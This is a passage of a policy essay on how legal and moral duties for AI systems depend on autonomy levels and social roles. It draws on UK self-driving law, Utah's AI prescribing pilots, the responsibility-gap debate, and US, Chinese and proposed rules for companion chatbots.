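- **Consultant (level 3).** The agent plans and does the work but asks him which account to use and when to pay. He can request changes, though he may have no way to take the controls.
- **Approver (level 4).** He decided in advance that payments need his consent. A message asks whether to pay £640 for gas, and he taps "yes".
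- **Observer (level 5).** The agent pays. He can read about it in a log, and his only control is an emergency off-switch.

At level 1 he handles the false account number himself, so we can fairly expect him to check it. At level 5 he has no chance to check it before the payment goes out, so any duty to compare the number with last month's has to fall on whoever built or supplied the agent.

Level 4 is harder because he did approve the payment, but if the message showed the amount and left out the account number, his approval was worth little. The supplier's most important duty here is to show him the changed account number. Feng, McDonald and Zhang list "meaningless rubber stamping" among the unsolved problems at this level, along with getting an agent to recognise which actions are consequential enough to need approval. They also point out that if one simple approval lets a level 4 agent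 do what a level 5 agent does, the risks are similar. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, cite a study in which some participants misunderstood when they had to take over from an agent.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang propose that an outside body certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, for a given set of tools and a given environment. Testers would first run the agent alone on a set of tasks, then gradually add help from a user until its success rate passed a threshold. But this test would partly measure competence, which the scale is meant to leave out. A payment agent that never consults anyone and often pays the wrong account would fail the first round, and could end up with a lower autonomy rating than a more accurate agent that also never consults anyone.

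### What a system can do and what it may do

A junior surgeon may be able to perform an operation alone and still need a consultant's permission. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) apply the same distinction to AI agents at the oil company ExxonMobil, where they work. They give each system an Autonomous Capability Level, from C1 to C5, for what it can technically do, and an Allowed Autonomy Level, from A1 to A5, for what the organisation permits.

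At A1, a person invokes the system for each small task. At A2, the system advises and people act. At A3, it acts under supervision, and people must be able to approve its actions, reverse them or limit the damage. At A4, people set goals and limits but do not approve each step, and at A5, they set only policies. Reviewers first assess the system's capability, which caps the level they can allow. If the risk at that level is unacceptable, they choose a lower one. If it is unacceptable even at A1, they send the system back for redesign.

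One of the company's systems finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. It can plan and run a whole repair (C4), but the company allows it only A3 because an unsupervised repair could corrupt other data downstream. Another system helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It could act at A3, but the company restricts it to advice (A2) because interpreting the reports takes an engineer's judgment and a wrong choice of equipment is hard to undo once the equipment is down a well.

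The adviser is allowed less autonomy because its mistakes could be worse. If a regulator scaled safety duties to permitted autonomy, it would therefore put lighter duties on the system the company considers more dangerous. An inspector would need to know both the level of autonomy and why the company chose it.

The two cases show how a company can use the ratings, but they provide no evidence that the ratings reduce accidents. The decisive step, judging whether a risk is acceptable, relies on the company's existing questionnaires, so a careless company could follow the same procedure and allow too much. Permissions also need to be enforced, because a policy document alone would not stop the data-repair system from starting a job. That system has limits on how often it can repeat a step and keeps a record that nobody can alter.

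### Who answers for a self-driving car in Britain?

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* ties responsibility for driving to a single threshold, which is whether the vehicle travels "autonomously". A vehicle does so if its equipment controls it and no person is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. A car whose driver has to watch the road does not meet this threshold, however well it steers.

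Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government may authorise a vehicle that can drive itself safely and legally. Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company of good repute and sound finances that is generally responsible for ensuring the vehicle continues to meet that standard. Part 2 of the Act makes the person in the driving seat a "user-in-charge", who commits no offence through the way the vehicle drives itself.

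Suppose a woman reads a book while her authorised car drives itself along a motorway. If the car speeds, she commits no offence. The car then detects roadworks it cannot handle and issues a "transition demand", which gives her a set period to take control. During that period, the car must keep driving safely, and it must deal safely with her failure to respond. Once the period ends, she is responsible for the driving again, even if she is still reading. But if the car fails to deal safely with her lack of response, for example by stopping abruptly in the fast lane, she keeps her immunity for the consequences.

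Other duties stay with the user-in-charge throughout. She must pay tolls, and she is responsible for where the car is left if she chooses to walk away from it. She also commits an offence if she turns on the self-driving feature when a careful user would have seen that the car's condition made it dangerous. If a vehicle has no user-in-charge, a licensed operator is responsible for detecting and responding to problems during the journey. Anyone who runs such a vehicle without an authorised feature and a licensed operator can go to prison for up to two years, or for life if it kills someone.

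When a self-driving car commits a traffic infraction, the company responsible for it is not prosecuted in the driver's place. Instead, the government can suspend or withdraw the car's authorisation and, according to the law firm CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, order redress for people who suffered loss through a breach of the rules. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from a European think tank, therefore simplifies when it describes the manufacturer or software developer as directly liable for offences resulting from the way the vehicle drives. The driver's duty to obey the law at each moment is replaced by the company's duty to maintain the driving ability of every car it is responsible for.

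The standard of driving changes much less. Under the Act, the government's safety principles must aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The UK government's *Automated vehicles* (June 2026) proposed setting the standard at exactly that level. This is higher than the average driver's standard, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted. Some earlier respondents had found it too low for machines, while industry respondents objected that nobody had defined a measurable higher standard.

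No court has tested the scheme. The government cannot authorise any vehicle until the safety principles take effect, and these were still in draft in June. In October, the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) reported that companies were testing vehicles in the city and hoped to start passenger services under a separate permit scheme later in the year.

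### The European Parliament's sliding scale

In February 2017, seven years before the UK Act, the European Parliament proposed a gradual transfer of responsibility in its resolution *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*. Liability should be proportional to the instructions people had given a robot and to its degree of autonomy. The more a robot could learn or act for itself, and the longer its training, the more responsibility its trainer should bear.

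Suppose a hospital spends six months training a delivery robot in its corridors, and the robot then runs over a visitor's foot. Holding the hospital more responsible because of that training seems fair if the training caused the accident, but less fair if a sensor failed. The resolution also did not explain how a court should turn a degree of autonomy into a share of the damages. Autonomy levels are categories, so a Level 4 car is not twice as autonomous as a Level 2 car.

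The resolution was not binding. It asked the European Commission to draft legislation, but the Commission never proposed the sliding scale. The Parliament's better-known suggestion was a possible legal status of "electronic persons" for sophisticated robots. Experts protested against it in an open letter in 2018, and a Commission expert group rejected the idea the following year. In October 2020 the Parliament instead proposed strict liability for operators of high-risk AI systems and fault-based liability for operators of other AI systems. Autonomy was now one factor in deciding which systems were high-risk, alongside the severity and likelihood of harm and the context of use.

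In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made fault easier to prove, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. The revised Product Liability Directive, passed in 2024, makes manufacturers liable for defective software as well as hardware, however autonomous the product is.

### Can a harm be nobody's fault?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. He reasoned that people are responsible only for what they control, and that controlling a machine requires being able to predict what it will do. The behaviour of a machine that learns in use depends on what happens to it after it leaves the factory, so neither its manufacturer nor its operator can predict that behaviour, even in principle. It would be unjust to blame either of them, and blaming the machine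 makes no sense. Matthias concluded that society must either do without such machines or accept the gap.

Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. Blaming its programmers may be unfair, because they may have warned that it could choose the wrong targets, and an autonomous machine's choices go beyond what they wrote. The more the aircraft chooses for itself, the less fair it is to blame the officer who sent it. The aircraft cannot suffer, so nobody can punish it. Sparrow argues that a just war requires someone to be responsible for such deaths, and that using these weapons would therefore be wrong.

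Legal scholars have similar worries and increasingly question whether liability rules designed for human agency suit AI agents, as Herbosch (2025) notes in *Liability for AI Agents*. But the legal gap is narrower than the argument about prediction suggests. Negligence requires only that the defendant could have anticipated the type of harm, as Interface explains. Anyone who supplies an agent that pays bills can foresee forged bills, even if nobody could have predicted that the payment agent would fall for one particular forged gas bill. Matthias's argument works best for kinds of harm that nobody had reason to expect, and an agent that can do almost anything may well cause some.

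Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) offer another reply in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, which sets two conditions for such control. The system must respond to the relevant facts around it and to the moral reasons that matter to the people who design and deploy it. It must also be possible to trace what the system does to at least one person who understands its abilities and accepts responsibility for its effects. Neither condition requires anyone to watch the system as it acts. The gap then becomes a reason to impose a duty before deployment. A company should not deploy a payment agent until someone there understands it well enough to answer for it. But the company could appoint that person in name only, making them what Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a system they barely control.

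Strict liability compensates victims without assigning blame. Morgan, in *Tort and Autonomous Vehicle Accidents*, explains that compensation for road accidents in England and Wales depends on a negligent driver with compulsory insurance, and that an accident caused by an autonomous vehicle has no such driver. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer pays the victim anyway and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible. The change may be smaller than it sounds, because Morgan notes that courts already judge insured drivers by a standard that can come close to strict liability. The scheme helps injured people who need compensation, but it doesn't answer Sparrow, who wanted someone to be accountable for the deaths as well as someone to pay.

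Interface also warns that if liability shifts away from users, people might deploy highly autonomous agents carelessly because they expect to be "off the hook" for the damage. The brief therefore recommends that users keep a duty to choose an agent with care. That duty matters more for AI agents than for cars, because no regulator authorises agents before people use them.

### An AI prescriber with less and less review

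Utah is testing how far a state can reduce supervision of a medical decision. In October 2026 it began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that the AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, and that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a physician reviews the decisions afterwards, and from then on a physician checks a weekly sample.

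Utah can make an agreement that adjusts how an existing rule applies to one AI product for a limited, supervised period. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office cannot grant such an agreement without the agency that regulates the industry. Sunil (2026) reports in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* that the state's pilot of AI acne prescriptions lasts one year.

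Of the five user roles, the physician is an approver for the first 100 patients and close to an observer afterwards. At the 101st patient, the physician's duty changes from preventing bad prescriptions to finding them after patients may already have the cream. Once weekly sampling begins, physicians never see most prescriptions.

The number of cases reviewed limits what the reviews can establish. If physicians find no serious error in the first 100 cases, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. After 500 cases without a serious error, that upper limit falls to about 0.6 percent. Both figures assume that reviewers catch every error and that later patients resemble earlier ones. Sampling is even less effective at catching rare errors. If 1 percent of prescriptions were wrong and a physician checked 20 a week, the sample would contain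 no wrong prescription in about four weeks out of five. That may be acceptable for mild skin treatments.

Utah's earlier pilot with the company Doctronic, which covers renewals of 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as diabetes and depression, has longer stages. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that physicians review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. Doctronic's AI gets closer supervision than Nolla's, even though it continues a treatment that a clinician has already chosen, while Nolla's makes a new decision. A plausible reason is that a mistake with a diabetes drug can do far more damage than a mistake with an acne cream. But the pilots also differ in company and date, and two pilots are too few to confirm this explanation.

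Even the longer stages did not satisfy Utah's medical licensing board, whose April 2026 letter strongly recommended suspending the Doctronic pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) records that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter.

Responsibility for the AI's mistakes is also unclear. A source quoted by Drug Topics (2026) said that a Doctronic physician will still be listed as the prescriber in later phases, when the AI decides independently, and that the company has accepted liability for itself and its physicians. But Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, told Marketplace (*Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, 2026) that courts have not yet worked out whether the company has the responsibility that a signing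 doctor normally would.

### Who owes the duty, and how strict should it be?

Autonomy may be a better guide to who owes a duty than to how strict the duty should be. The strongest argument against this is that a supervisor is a safeguard, and whoever removes a safeguard should make up for it. Suppose an AI prescriber makes a harmful mistake in 1 case out of 100, and a physician catches nine out of ten of those mistakes. A harmful mistake then reaches the patient in 1 case out of 1,000. To remove the physician without raising the risk, the developer would have to cut the AI's rate of harmful mistakes to a tenth of what it was, so in this case less supervision means a much stricter duty.

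But suppose the physician catches only one mistake in ten. Nine harmful prescriptions in 1,000 already reach patients, and removing the physician raises that to ten. The system moves between the same two autonomy levels in both cases, but the developer has far less to make up for in the second. The calculation depends on how many mistakes the supervisor catches, which autonomy levels don't measure. The calculation also leaves out how harmful each mistake is.

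Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate severity on a separate scale, which they call efficacy. The rating depends on how much an agent can change its environment and whether that environment is simulated, reachable only through people, or physical. AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model with access to software tools, both have an autonomy rating of A.3. But AlphaGo's efficacy rating is E.1 and Claude's is E.3, because AlphaGo can affect only a game of Go. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel want real-time oversight to increase with autonomy, but they use efficacy to judge how much risk a system poses.

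Interface links autonomy to stricter liability. It suggests that its level 5 agents may be dangerous enough for strict liability (liability without fault) because they combine very open-ended access to the outside world with little human oversight. Without that access, the case for strict liability mostly disappears, even if nobody is supervising the agents.

Autonomy is more useful for deciding who owes the duty, but it can show that the user has lost control without showing who has gained it. If the payment agent sends £640 to a fraudster, the duty could fall on the firm that trained the model, the firm that connected it to a bank account or perhaps the bank. Interface groups the upstream firms together as "the developer" and would often hold them jointly responsible. The brief is also inconsistent about when responsibility begins to move away from the user. One passage leaves the user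 responsible for level 3 agents, while another starts the transfer at level 3. Britain avoids this uncertainty by requiring every authorised car to have one named company responsible for it. In Utah, a prescription may still carry the name of a physician who never read it.

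## Which duties come with acting as a nurse, companion or tutor?

A physician who prescribes for a patient owes that patient more than a passer-by with the same medical knowledge would, because of the physician's role. In his influential paper *Role Obligations* (1994), the philosopher Michael Hardimon defines a role obligation as a moral requirement that attaches to a position in an institution, such as a hospital or a family. The function of the role determines what the obligation requires, and holding the role is itself a reason to fulfil it. A nurse, for example, checks a patient's drug chart because that is part of nursing, and she doesn't have to decide each time whether checking it is for the best.

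Hardimon thinks a chosen role binds a person because they chose it freely. He argues that an unchosen role, such as being a daughter, binds a person only if they would accept it after thinking about what it involves.

In *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985), Robert Goodin argues that we have special duties to people whose interests depend heavily on what we do, whether or not we agreed to help them. In his view, a promise matters mainly because someone relies on it. He also worries that dependence invites exploitation when one side has more power, the weaker side needs what the stronger provides and cannot get it elsewhere, and the stronger side can withhold it at will. He wants society to reduce this kind of dependence as well as police it.

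A lawyer owes fiduciary duties both because the lawyer has agreed to act for the client and because the client cannot easily check the work. The duty of care requires competence, and the duty of loyalty requires putting the client's interests first. A lawyer who secretly takes a commission for recommending an investment breaches the duty of loyalty even if the investment does well.

### Which reasons survive when a product fills the role?

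A tutoring app cannot agree to teach or reflect on whether it would accept the job, so Hardimon's reasons can bind the company but not the software. The company chose to offer tutoring and could have sold something else, but this gives it only the duties that belong to that role.

Goodin's reason applies more easily to AI, because it does not require the AI to have a mind. A child who learns algebra only from an app depends on its accuracy as much as she would on a teacher's. The duty falls on the people whose decisions affect her, who are mostly at the company. The lonely man who confides in a text assistant every night may also meet Goodin's conditions for exploitable dependence. He needs the conversations, he has nobody else to talk to, and the company can change or withdraw the assistant at will. A customer with the same subscription but several close friends would not meet them.

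Loyalty is harder to transfer to a chatbot. A company that earns money from subscriptions has a reason to keep a user talking even when he would be better off phoning his sister. Jack Balkin has proposed treating companies that hold sensitive personal data as "information fiduciaries", which would owe their users loyalty. Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that company directors already owe loyalty to the company and its shareholders, whose interests may conflict with users' interests. A lawyer can turn down a client whose interests conflict with another's, but a company that profits from users' attention has this conflict with all of them. A rule of loyalty would therefore have to restrict how the company makes money, as well as what its chatbot says.

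### What people expect from each role

People often expect machines to behave as a human in a similar position would. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) describes an imagined user who tells a chatbot that they are lonely and depressed and have nobody to talk to. The chatbot replies that it can't discuss their personal life and recommends looking elsewhere. This reply would look like a malfunction in a mental health screener, but might look like a sensible limit in a maths tutor.

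The paper explains the difference through four functions a relationship can serve: care, exchange, authority and sex. For each pair of roles, a society expects some functions and discourages others, with varying strength. People expect a parent to care for a child and have authority over them, and they strongly forbid anything sexual between them. They expect friends to care for each other without tracking who owes what. They expect a boss and an employee to track what each owes the other, and the boss to have authority over the employee.

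| Function | What it involves between people | What an AI system lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Helping someone because they need it, without expecting repayment | Concern for the user's welfare; its help may end when the payments do |
| Transaction | Exchanging benefits fairly and keeping track of them | Anything to gain for itself; the real exchange is with the company |
| Hierarchy | Following someone who has legitimate authority | Arguably, the moral responsibility that authority requires |
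| Mating | Forming sexual and romantic bonds | Desire and attachment, which it can only simulate |

The table follows the paper's working assumption that current AI systems are not conscious. The evidence for the underlying model comes from studies of human relationships. In American samples, the expectations people attached to a relationship predicted their moral judgments of behaviour within it better than genetic relatedness or social closeness did. Testing whether people judge an AI tutor by the same standards as a human one would require separate experiments.

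Earp and colleagues stress that their model describes what people expect and does not establish that those expectations are right. Patients once expected doctors to decide for them, and many now expect to share the decision. A law based on today's expectations of AI companions could likewise soon be out of date. These expectations still help predict when users will trust a system and therefore be vulnerable to it.

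Some of the hardest cases involve both care and authority. A human carer may sometimes stop a confused patient from leaving the building and can be held accountable for doing so. The paper asks whether an AI caregiver should be able to lock the doors. It suggests, as one option, letting competent users agree in advance to be overruled, as Ulysses did when he had himself tied to the mast. The old woman with the home-care humanoid could tell it in the morning not to let her use the stairs alone at night. The care agency should decide before it delivers the robot which instruction would count if she changed her mind at midnight.

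Designers of companion apps also face a dilemma over how often to remind users that the app feels nothing and that a company runs it. Constant reminders may upset some users, but if reminders are rare, users may confide more in the app because they believe or imagine that it has their interests at heart.

### The company behind the relationship

Most relationships with an AI system also involve a relationship with its provider. Earp and colleagues compare this with a family that employs a nanny. If the parents can no longer afford her, they will normally try to prepare the child for the change, because they care about the child for its own sake. A company has no such built-in concern for a user who loses an AI companion, and the companion cannot develop it either.

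After an update in 2023, chatbots on the companion app Replika stopped responding to sexual advances. In the model's terms, the company had removed the mating function from relationships that about half of its users had designated as romantic. The company may have had good reasons, but many users found the change distressing. Unlike a human partner who ends a romance, a company can end thousands overnight with one product decision.

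A provider's control also makes it possible to hold someone to a duty. When people run an openly available model on their own computers, no company can change its personality or raise the price, but no company can notice that a user is in danger or correct a fault in their copy either. A rule that relies on a provider to monitor conversations cannot protect these users.

### Assigned, claimed and occupied roles

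A system's assigned role is the one its maker intends. Its claimed role is the one that its marketing or the system itself asserts, and its occupied role is the one that users in fact give it. These can come apart:

- A company that builds a program to teach fractions assigns it the role of tutor.
- A chatbot that tells a user it is a licensed psychologist claims that role, even if its maker built it for entertainment.
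- A robot that an old person bought for cleaning may come to occupy the role of main companion, an example from Ning and Ding (2026), in *Beyond Tools and Persons*. Its technical specifications need not change at all.

A single system can also move between roles. Suppose a 14-year-old girl starts using an AI homework tutor in September. In October an update makes it chattier, and it starts telling her that it is her friend and is always there for her. By December her parents are separating, and she talks to it about them every evening. The maker still describes the system as a maths tutor in its documents, but the system has claimed to be her friend and now acts as something close to a counsellor.

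If legal duties depend only on the assigned role, the maker of a maths app owes a child who uses it accurate maths and little else. The claimed role is easy to check, since an inspector can read the advertisements and test what the app says about itself. The occupied role is the best guide to how much the child depends on the app, but the maker didn't choose it and may not know about it. Ignorance is only a limited excuse, because the company probably stores her conversations and could find out that few of them are still about maths, although it would have to analyse a child's private messages to do so.

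### Laws on companion chatbots

California's companion law, in force since January 2026, can apply to AI systems that were not assigned the role of companion. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers AI systems with a natural language interface that give adaptive, human-like responses and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs". The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims notes that a chatbot's purpose does not determine whether the law covers it, unless an exemption applies. Bots used only for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical assistance are exempt. So are certain video-game characters that can talk only about the game, and smart speakers that do not sustain a relationship.

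The law does not exempt homework help, so it probably covers the girl's tutor once the tutor can sustain a friendship across sessions. It probably covers the home-care humanoid too, because its definition of a companion chatbot does not exclude systems with bodies.

New York's companion law took effect two months before California's. Its definition refers to a system's ability to remember a user's history and to start unsolicited prompts, which California's does not. *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, therefore considers California's definition slightly broader. New York also exempts systems primarily designed and marketed to improve efficiency or to help with research or technical work, whereas California's corresponding exemption depends on what the bot is used for. The lonely man's text assistant could therefore count as a companion in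 California but be exempt in New York.

New York and California impose a similar core duty on providers of AI companions. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701* forbids anyone to provide an AI companion without a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring the user to a crisis service. California also requires a protocol with crisis referrals. Operators there must publish the protocol's details and, from July 2027, report each year how many referrals they made.

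New York and California differ on when operators must remind users that they are not communicating with a human. *N.Y. General Business § 1702* requires operators to tell every user this when an interaction begins, though not more than once a day, and at least every three hours while it continues. California requires the three-hour reminder only for users the operator knows are minors. Other users must get a notice only if a reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human.

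A girl in California who talked to her tutor for two hours and fifty minutes every evening would spend almost 20 hours a week with it and never reach the three-hour reminder. The rule is based on session length, which is easy to check, but dependence can also build up over many shorter sessions.

California lets anyone injured by a violation of its companion bot law sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. In New York, the attorney general enforces the state's companion bot law, and Mondaq's *State Companion Bot Laws* puts the maximum penalty at $15,000 a day.

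### Stricter duties toward children

Both states added stronger laws for children in 2026. California's governor signed SB 1119 on 10 September. It limits how long minors can use chatbots and requires operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, supported the bill.

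The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026) analyses the version of the bill that legislators considered in July. That version kept the earlier definition of a companion chatbot and set default limits for a child of one hour per conversation and two hours a day, which only a parent could change. By default, the chatbot's memory of their conversations would also last no more than 48 hours, which would make it harder for a friendship to develop.

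That version also restricted which roles a chatbot could take on with a child. The chatbot could not claim to be conscious or human and, with some exceptions, could not try to diagnose or treat her. It also could not be "excessively sycophantic", meaning that it could not flatter her to keep her engaged in a way that was likely to impair her judgment. Operators would have to assess risks using data from actual use, so a maker could not rely on its own documentation. The bill excluded universities that provide a chatbot only for educational settings and employers that provide one only for the workplace.

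New York's second law, signed on 28 October, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It bans twelve categories of chatbot behaviour toward users under 18. Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, reports that a companion may not use flattery, encourage secrecy, or suggest to a child that it is a real person with emotions, opinions or an actual relationship with them. LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, reports that the maximum penalty is $25,000 per violation and that providers must verify users' ages. By July, twelve states had passed some kind of chatbot safety law.

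Age-based rules fit Goodin's argument quite well, since children are usually more dependent than adults and less able to judge a product. But age is a rough measure of dependence, so the new protections exclude the lonely man and cover a cheerful 17-year-old who asks a chatbot about football.

China's internet regulator addressed other kinds of vulnerability in its December 2025 draft rules for AI services that imitate human personality and interact with users emotionally. Providers would have to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and a human would have to take over a conversation if a user explicitly threatened suicide. Providers could not design services with the goal of replacing social contact. They could offer companions to elderly users but could not simulate those users' relatives.

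### Laws on professional titles and work

Nursing and therapy are licensed professions, so legislators can protect them by extending existing licensing rules. California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, prohibits companies that develop or deploy AI from using words in a system's advertising or output that falsely suggest that it holds a healthcare licence or that a licensed human is providing the advice. Oregon's 2025 law bars any "nonhuman entity" from using nursing titles such as "registered nurse". The care agency would break this rule if it advertised its humanoid as a registered nurse in Oregon, even if the robot never made a mistake.

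Both laws regulate the claimed role. A company could comply by renaming its "AI nurse" a "care assistant" while the system kept giving the same patients the same advice. The new name would help a patient who would have trusted the title, but not one who trusts the system because it has always been kind to her. Title laws also do little for tutoring or friendship, because tutors and friends don't need a licence.

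Illinois went further in August 2025 by regulating the practice of therapy. Under its law, only licensed professionals may provide therapy, and they may not let AI make therapeutic decisions on its own or communicate therapeutically with clients. They may use it for administrative tasks and, under certain conditions, for other support such as preparing notes. Each violation can cost up to $10,000. The law exempts peer support and self-help material that does not claim to be therapy, so the boundary again depends partly on what a company says it is selling. The girl's tutor may be doing something a therapist would do if it comforts her about her parents, but its maker has never offered therapy.

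| Law or draft | What brings a system under it | Role it mainly catches | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Ability to meet social needs and sustain a relationship | One it could occupy | In force |
| New York companion law | Design that simulates a continuing relationship | Assigned | In force |
| California SB 1119 | Same companion definition in the July version, with duties toward children | One it could occupy | Signed in September 2026 |
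| New York law on minors | Companion behaviour toward users under 18 | Mainly claimed | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| California AB 489 | Words implying a healthcare licence | Claimed | In force |
| Oregon nursing titles | Use of a nursing title by a nonhuman entity | Claimed | In force |
| Illinois therapy law | Offering or delivering therapy | Claimed and assigned | In force |
| China's draft rules | Human-like personality and emotional interaction | Assigned | Draft published December 2025 |

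None of these laws depends directly on the role a particular user has given a particular system. California's law comes closest. It applies to systems based on what they can do, which a company can assess before it knows who its customers will be. But it also covers many chatbots that no user treats as a friend.

### Two proposals that give priority to relationships

Ning and Ding want regulators to measure the occupied role directly. Their classification scores a system as minimal, moderate or deep on each of four dimensions. The "cyber" dimension covers computing, memory and decisions made without a person; the physical dimension covers movement and handling objects. The social dimension covers relationships and dependence, and the "thinking" dimension covers planning and setting goals. The scores place the system in one of three tiers:

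- **Confined Actors**, such as factory arms and recommendation algorithms, have little social involvement. Stricter product safety and liability rules would cover them.
- **Socially-Aware Interactors**, such as AI tutors and care robots, have at least moderate social involvement. Their makers and deployers would owe duties of care to the people affected, including openness about the system's limits and continuity of service.
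- **CPST-Integrated Agents** (the letters stand for the four dimensions) are deeply involved in all of them and pursue long-term goals. The authors have mainly future systems in mind and would give them a limited form of legal personhood.

The social score gets priority, so a factory arm strong enough to kill someone can belong in the lowest tier while a weak companion robot belongs in the middle one. This makes sense if the tiers decide which kind of duty applies. Ning and Ding avoid treating them as a ranking of danger by keeping the ordinary machine safety rules alongside their own.

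Because roles change, regulators would reassess a system after a major update, after a set period such as twelve months, or when users reported a significant change in their relationship with it. The girl's tutor might be reassessed in October because of its update, and again in December if her parents complained. Independent auditors would check the maker's own scores, since a maker might hide how attached its users were to get a lower tier.

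It isn't clear whether the auditors would classify the whole product or each robot. Suppose a company sells 50,000 cleaning robots and 1,000 of them become someone's main companion. Those 1,000 people may be harmed if the company shuts down the service. If the whole product moves up a tier, the company also owes relational duties to the other 49,000 customers, who only use the robot to clean floors. If only the 1,000 robots move up, somebody has to identify them by asking people or monitoring them at home.

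The paper also gives inconsistent rules for the middle tier. One part requires at least moderate involvement in three dimensions, while another makes any system with moderate social involvement a candidate, whatever its other scores. The paper acknowledges that nobody has validated the combined scores and that the boundaries between tiers need more precise definitions.

*Alignment Is Not Enough* (Pasandi and Pasandi, 2026) proposes Relate, a framework that relies more on design features that a maker can identify before launch. Tier 0 is ordinary tool use, such as a single search query, and needs only ordinary product rules. At Tier 1 the system adapts to its user, who must be told about this and be able to control it. At Tier 2 it has features that encourage attachment, such as lasting memory and emotional mirroring. Its makers must watch for dependence and limit designs that maximise attachment.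 Tier 3 is for systems designed as companions. Their makers must also warn and support users before any change to the system's personality, and give stronger protection to vulnerable users.

The girl's tutor would start at Tier 1, because it adapts to how well she does at fractions. The October update might move it to Tier 2. Before releasing that update, the company would have to write a "relational impact assessment" covering whether the new features encourage attachment and whether the users include children. Assessing features beforehand looks more practical than measuring each user's relationship afterwards, and it puts the duty on the people who decided to make the tutor chattier. But a list of features could miss the cleaning robot, whose owner became attached to it though its design didn't encourage this.

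Pasandi and Pasandi apply the assessment to Replika as it was before the 2023 update and place it in Tier 3. Their rules would have required the company to warn users before changing their companions' personalities. They concede that the boundary between Tiers 1 and 2 is not sharp and that no validated questionnaire exists for assigning tiers. They overstate the regulatory gap when they say that no regulatory instrument distinguishes emotional bonds with AI from the use of a tool, since the companion laws in California and New York already did so in 2025.

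Relate also presents its duties as "graduated moral consideration" for AI systems. It argues for precaution because wrongly denying moral standing to a conscious system could allow real suffering, while wrongly granting it would lead only to unnecessary caution. That understates the possible harm in this setting, since protecting a chatbot's personality could delay the removal of a trait that harms its users. Most of the proposed duties can be justified without this argument. For example, warning people before their companion changes protects them whether or not the companion can suffer.

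### Can a rule about roles be precise enough?

Rules that use words such as "flattery" and "relationship" are hard to follow because the words are hard to define. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told Levy that several categories in New York's law for minors are broad or undefined. She questioned where "ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". A tutor that tells a pupil her second paragraph is much better than her first is giving both an opinion and a compliment. New York presumably does not want to ban that, but a cautious company might make its tutor useless to avoid a $25,000 penalty.

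Human roles are vague too, but courts can still decide whether a teacher or a nurse has behaved properly because schools, professional bodies and earlier cases have built up detailed standards over many years. AI companions have hardly any such history. Legislators can partly make up for this by regulating specific acts, such as claiming to be human or failing to refer a suicidal user for help. Those rules are narrower than a general duty to be a good companion, but a company can test its product against them before launch.

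Companies may also try to avoid a role by disclaiming it. A "for entertainment only" notice is easy to add, and under a rule based on marketing it might remove most of the duty. The older law on voluntary services suggests a better approach, since it requires anyone who starts providing a service to use reasonable care. A notice should count for less if the app then tells the girl that it is her friend, but it may reasonably count for more if the company has also stopped the app from saying so and directs personal conversations to a human.

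### Legal persons and tools

The most disputed part of Ning and Ding's proposal is legal personhood. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warned in *Of, for, and by the people* (2017) that people could use artificial persons to shield themselves from liability. Suppose the care agency's humanoid were a legal person with its own insurance policy for £50,000. If it dropped the old woman and caused £400,000 of harm, the agency could argue that her claim was against the robot. If that argument succeeded, she would be £350,000 short, and the people who chose a cheap gripper would pay her nothing.

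Ning and Ding acknowledge this risk, which they call "responsibility laundering". They also note that Idaho and Utah have declared that AI is not a legal person. They reply that a limited status, similar to a company's, would make it clearer who must answer for a highly autonomous system. But a law can do that without creating a new legal person. Britain's scheme for self-driving cars, for example, makes an existing company answerable and requires it to have sound finances.

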